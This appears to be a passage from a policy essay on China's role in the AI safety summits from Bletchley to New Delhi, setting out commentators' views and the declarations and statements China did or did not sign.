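Before the summit, Truss had written to Sunak asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She said "no reasonable person" would expect China to abide by what it agreed there, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), from the trade news site Telecoms.com, reports her argument that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. She also pointed out that Dowden had decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, and thought the same concerns should have guided the summit's guest list.

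Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher China policy, told Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, that the invitation was broadly good news. He saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and "then do their own thing", but he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had started.

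Truss's prediction is hard to test because the Declaration requires so little that a government could hardly break it. Her argument is therefore a better reason not to make too much of China's agreement than to keep China away. Seely's worry was more specific, and dividing the second day partly addressed it, since China was not in the meeting with the AI companies.

### A place on the sidelines

Chinese commentators had the opposite complaint. In September 2023, when British officials were saying only that China would attend in some capacity, the state-owned newspaper China Daily published an editorial titled *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation*. The paper called it "ludicrous" for a leading AI country to send a delegation to wait for decisions by "like-minded" governments. It blamed American objections and urged Britain to "show some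 backbone" and make China a full participant. Otherwise, it argued, the summit would merely help Washington impose its own rules.

About half of this came true. China endorsed the Declaration and took part in the ministers' session, but like-minded governments agreed on the testing plan without it, much as the paper had warned.

Even so, Chinese officials spoke well of the summit afterwards. Scott Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote a year later that China's leaders "now repeatedly praise" Bletchley's role in governing AI. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) called the invitation politically difficult but correct. Singer also reported that Chinese experts and officials had grown more concerned about catastrophic risks since the summit, and that the Communist Party's long-term plan of 2024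 called for a body to oversee AI safety. Bletchley did not necessarily cause this change, as several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had already co-signed a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI on 26 October 2023, days before the summit opened.

### A common language, or good optics

Analysts who welcomed China's presence mostly valued it for what it might make possible later. Michael Frank wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that China's part in the Declaration "establishes a common language" for discussing shared interests. Before the summit, Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) had advised Britain to "play the long game" and persuade doubters at home and among its allies that involving China was worthwhile. Matt Sheehan of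 the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Bradley's *When Rishi met Elon*, thought that getting China and the United States to share a stage and co-sign a statement was "a major achievement in itself".

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gave a more practical reason for including China. He argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that no set of rules would be truly global without China's signature, and that excluding China from the talks would not slow its AI development.

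*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was much less enthusiastic. It described the Declaration as a jumble of platitudes, and Raimondo and Wu's appearance on one stage as a good omen but hardly new. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, so China had been discussing AI with the rest of the world for years. That is a fair correction to some of the excitement, although the UNESCO text covered ethics in general, while the Declaration concentrated on the dangers of the most capable models.

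The deeper disagreement was over whether rivals can keep a shared interest separate from their other disputes. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that they can, citing the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both backed despite being on bad terms. Bill Drexel, the analyst who thought Wu's speech alluded to American chip restrictions, doubted it. American diplomats often complained to him that China put its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared concerns such as climate change and space debris. He also suspected that talking about safety might give China time to develop its own AI.

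Drexel's view implied that China would drift away from the process as relations with Washington worsened, or use it mainly to argue with the Americans, while Donelan's implied that China would keep attending and agreeing to things. The next summit gave some support to both views.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. It was again divided into a leaders' session and a ministers' session. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts used the same invitation list as at Bletchley and invited China only to the ministers' session. The sessions were on different days, rather than simultaneous as at Bletchley, so it was clear which one China was in.

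Some confusion followed anyway. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, a 2024 article from Brookings, another Washington think tank, noted that China had attended but had not signed the Seoul Declaration. It said the reason was "not entirely clear" but might be reluctance to join arrangements that China saw as centred on the West. A simpler reason is that the declaration came from the leaders' session, to which the hosts had not invited China. Journalists had made the same mistake about the safety-testing statement six months earlier.

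In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, ministers agreed to work out when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk, for instance by helping someone to acquire chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. China took part in the talks but did not sign, as Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*. The official text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), lists 27 countries and the EU.

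China's absence from that list means more than its absence from the safety-testing statement. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, and all of them except China signed the Ministerial Statement. This is the clearest case in the early summits of China attending but not signing the resulting statement.

China's reasons are still unknown. Brookings' suggestion about Western-centred arrangements may apply here, though it does not explain the Seoul Declaration. The hosts may also have made the statement awkward for China to sign. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), the ministers promised to carry out the themes of the leaders' declaration, which China had no part in agreeing. However, India and Switzerland also are not in the leaders' group, and both signed.

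Chinese organisations were more involved than their government. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent are on the list of participants. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, was one of 16 companies that promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release models whose risks exceeded limits the companies set themselves. Brookings thought Beijing had probably approved Zhipu's participation to see what would happen if leading Chinese firms joined such schemes.

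### The expert report and the later summits

China kept the most specific promise it made on the second day at Bletchley by nominating an expert for the State of the Science report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, as that report was later named, lists Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, as China's nominee to its panel.

China was still involved in the second edition, published in February 2026, which lists it among the countries that nominated advisers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. The United States, which had a Commerce Department lawyer on the earlier panel, is not listed. Hardly anyone had asked in 2023 whether the United States would stay involved, because sceptics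 were worried about China.

This is real but undemanding collaboration. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor their governments endorsed any policy by taking part.

China also attended later summits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* counted China among the participants at Bletchley, Seoul and, in February 2025, Paris. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology like Wu, spoke at the plenary in New Delhi in February 2026. He presented the same Global AI Governance Initiative that Wu had promoted at Bletchley and called for support for AI in developing countries, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, had taken part in several rounds of preparation and made recommendations on the summit's final documents.

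*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who described Chinese participation in New Delhi as "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. The two accounts are compatible if the participant meant companies and researchers, since a small official delegation would be easy to miss at an event that drew hundreds of thousands of people.

China, the United States and 84 other countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments. Donelan's claim is therefore reasonably accurate for attendance, scientific work and general declarations, but not for the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the only text here in which ministers were asked to start defining which risks were too severe.

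### Two tracks, and which one mattered

The divided second day at Bletchley could be a sensible model. Like-minded governments could talk to companies about national security without China present, and China could support shared science without opening its laboratories to foreigners. In 2024 Singer recommended a similar division, in which Britain would work with China on emergency preparedness and ways to verify safety tests, but screen technical exchanges for anything that might improve Chinese AI. Trager also thought it good to have "multiple irons in the fire", with the summits alongside the G7 and direct talks between the US and China.

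Others thought the broad talks mattered less than the testing agreement reached with the companies on the second day. In PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next*, Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, praised the government for getting China, the United States and the EU into the same room, but said the agreement with the companies was "much deeper" and "all about national security". The Lowy Institute also expected more from the testing agreement than from the Declaration, though it asked how global such work could be without China and Chinese companies.

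Warman's argument is stronger on substance. Brookings judged in 2024 that the new government institutes for AI safety were the most concrete result of the process, and the agreement to link them came from the narrow track. One policymaker had told CSIS that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers was meant to start with like-minded allies and expand from there. The testing group added no countries in the six months between Bletchley and Seoul, according to the UK government's text of the Seoul agreement.

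Meanwhile, China has put more effort into its own institutions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. That month a Chinese institute also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, a subject close to the one Britain had reserved for its like-minded guests.

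Xi called for a larger say for developing countries before the summit, so China already wanted a different forum. Its exclusion from the testing talks at Bletchley may have strengthened that wish but did not create it. Seely might say that China, by building elsewhere, had done its own thing after all.

The two governments have also continued to talk. *US-China Thaw* (Singh, 2026) reports that at a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to discuss the future of AI, though Singh otherwise found more pomp than achievement in the meeting.
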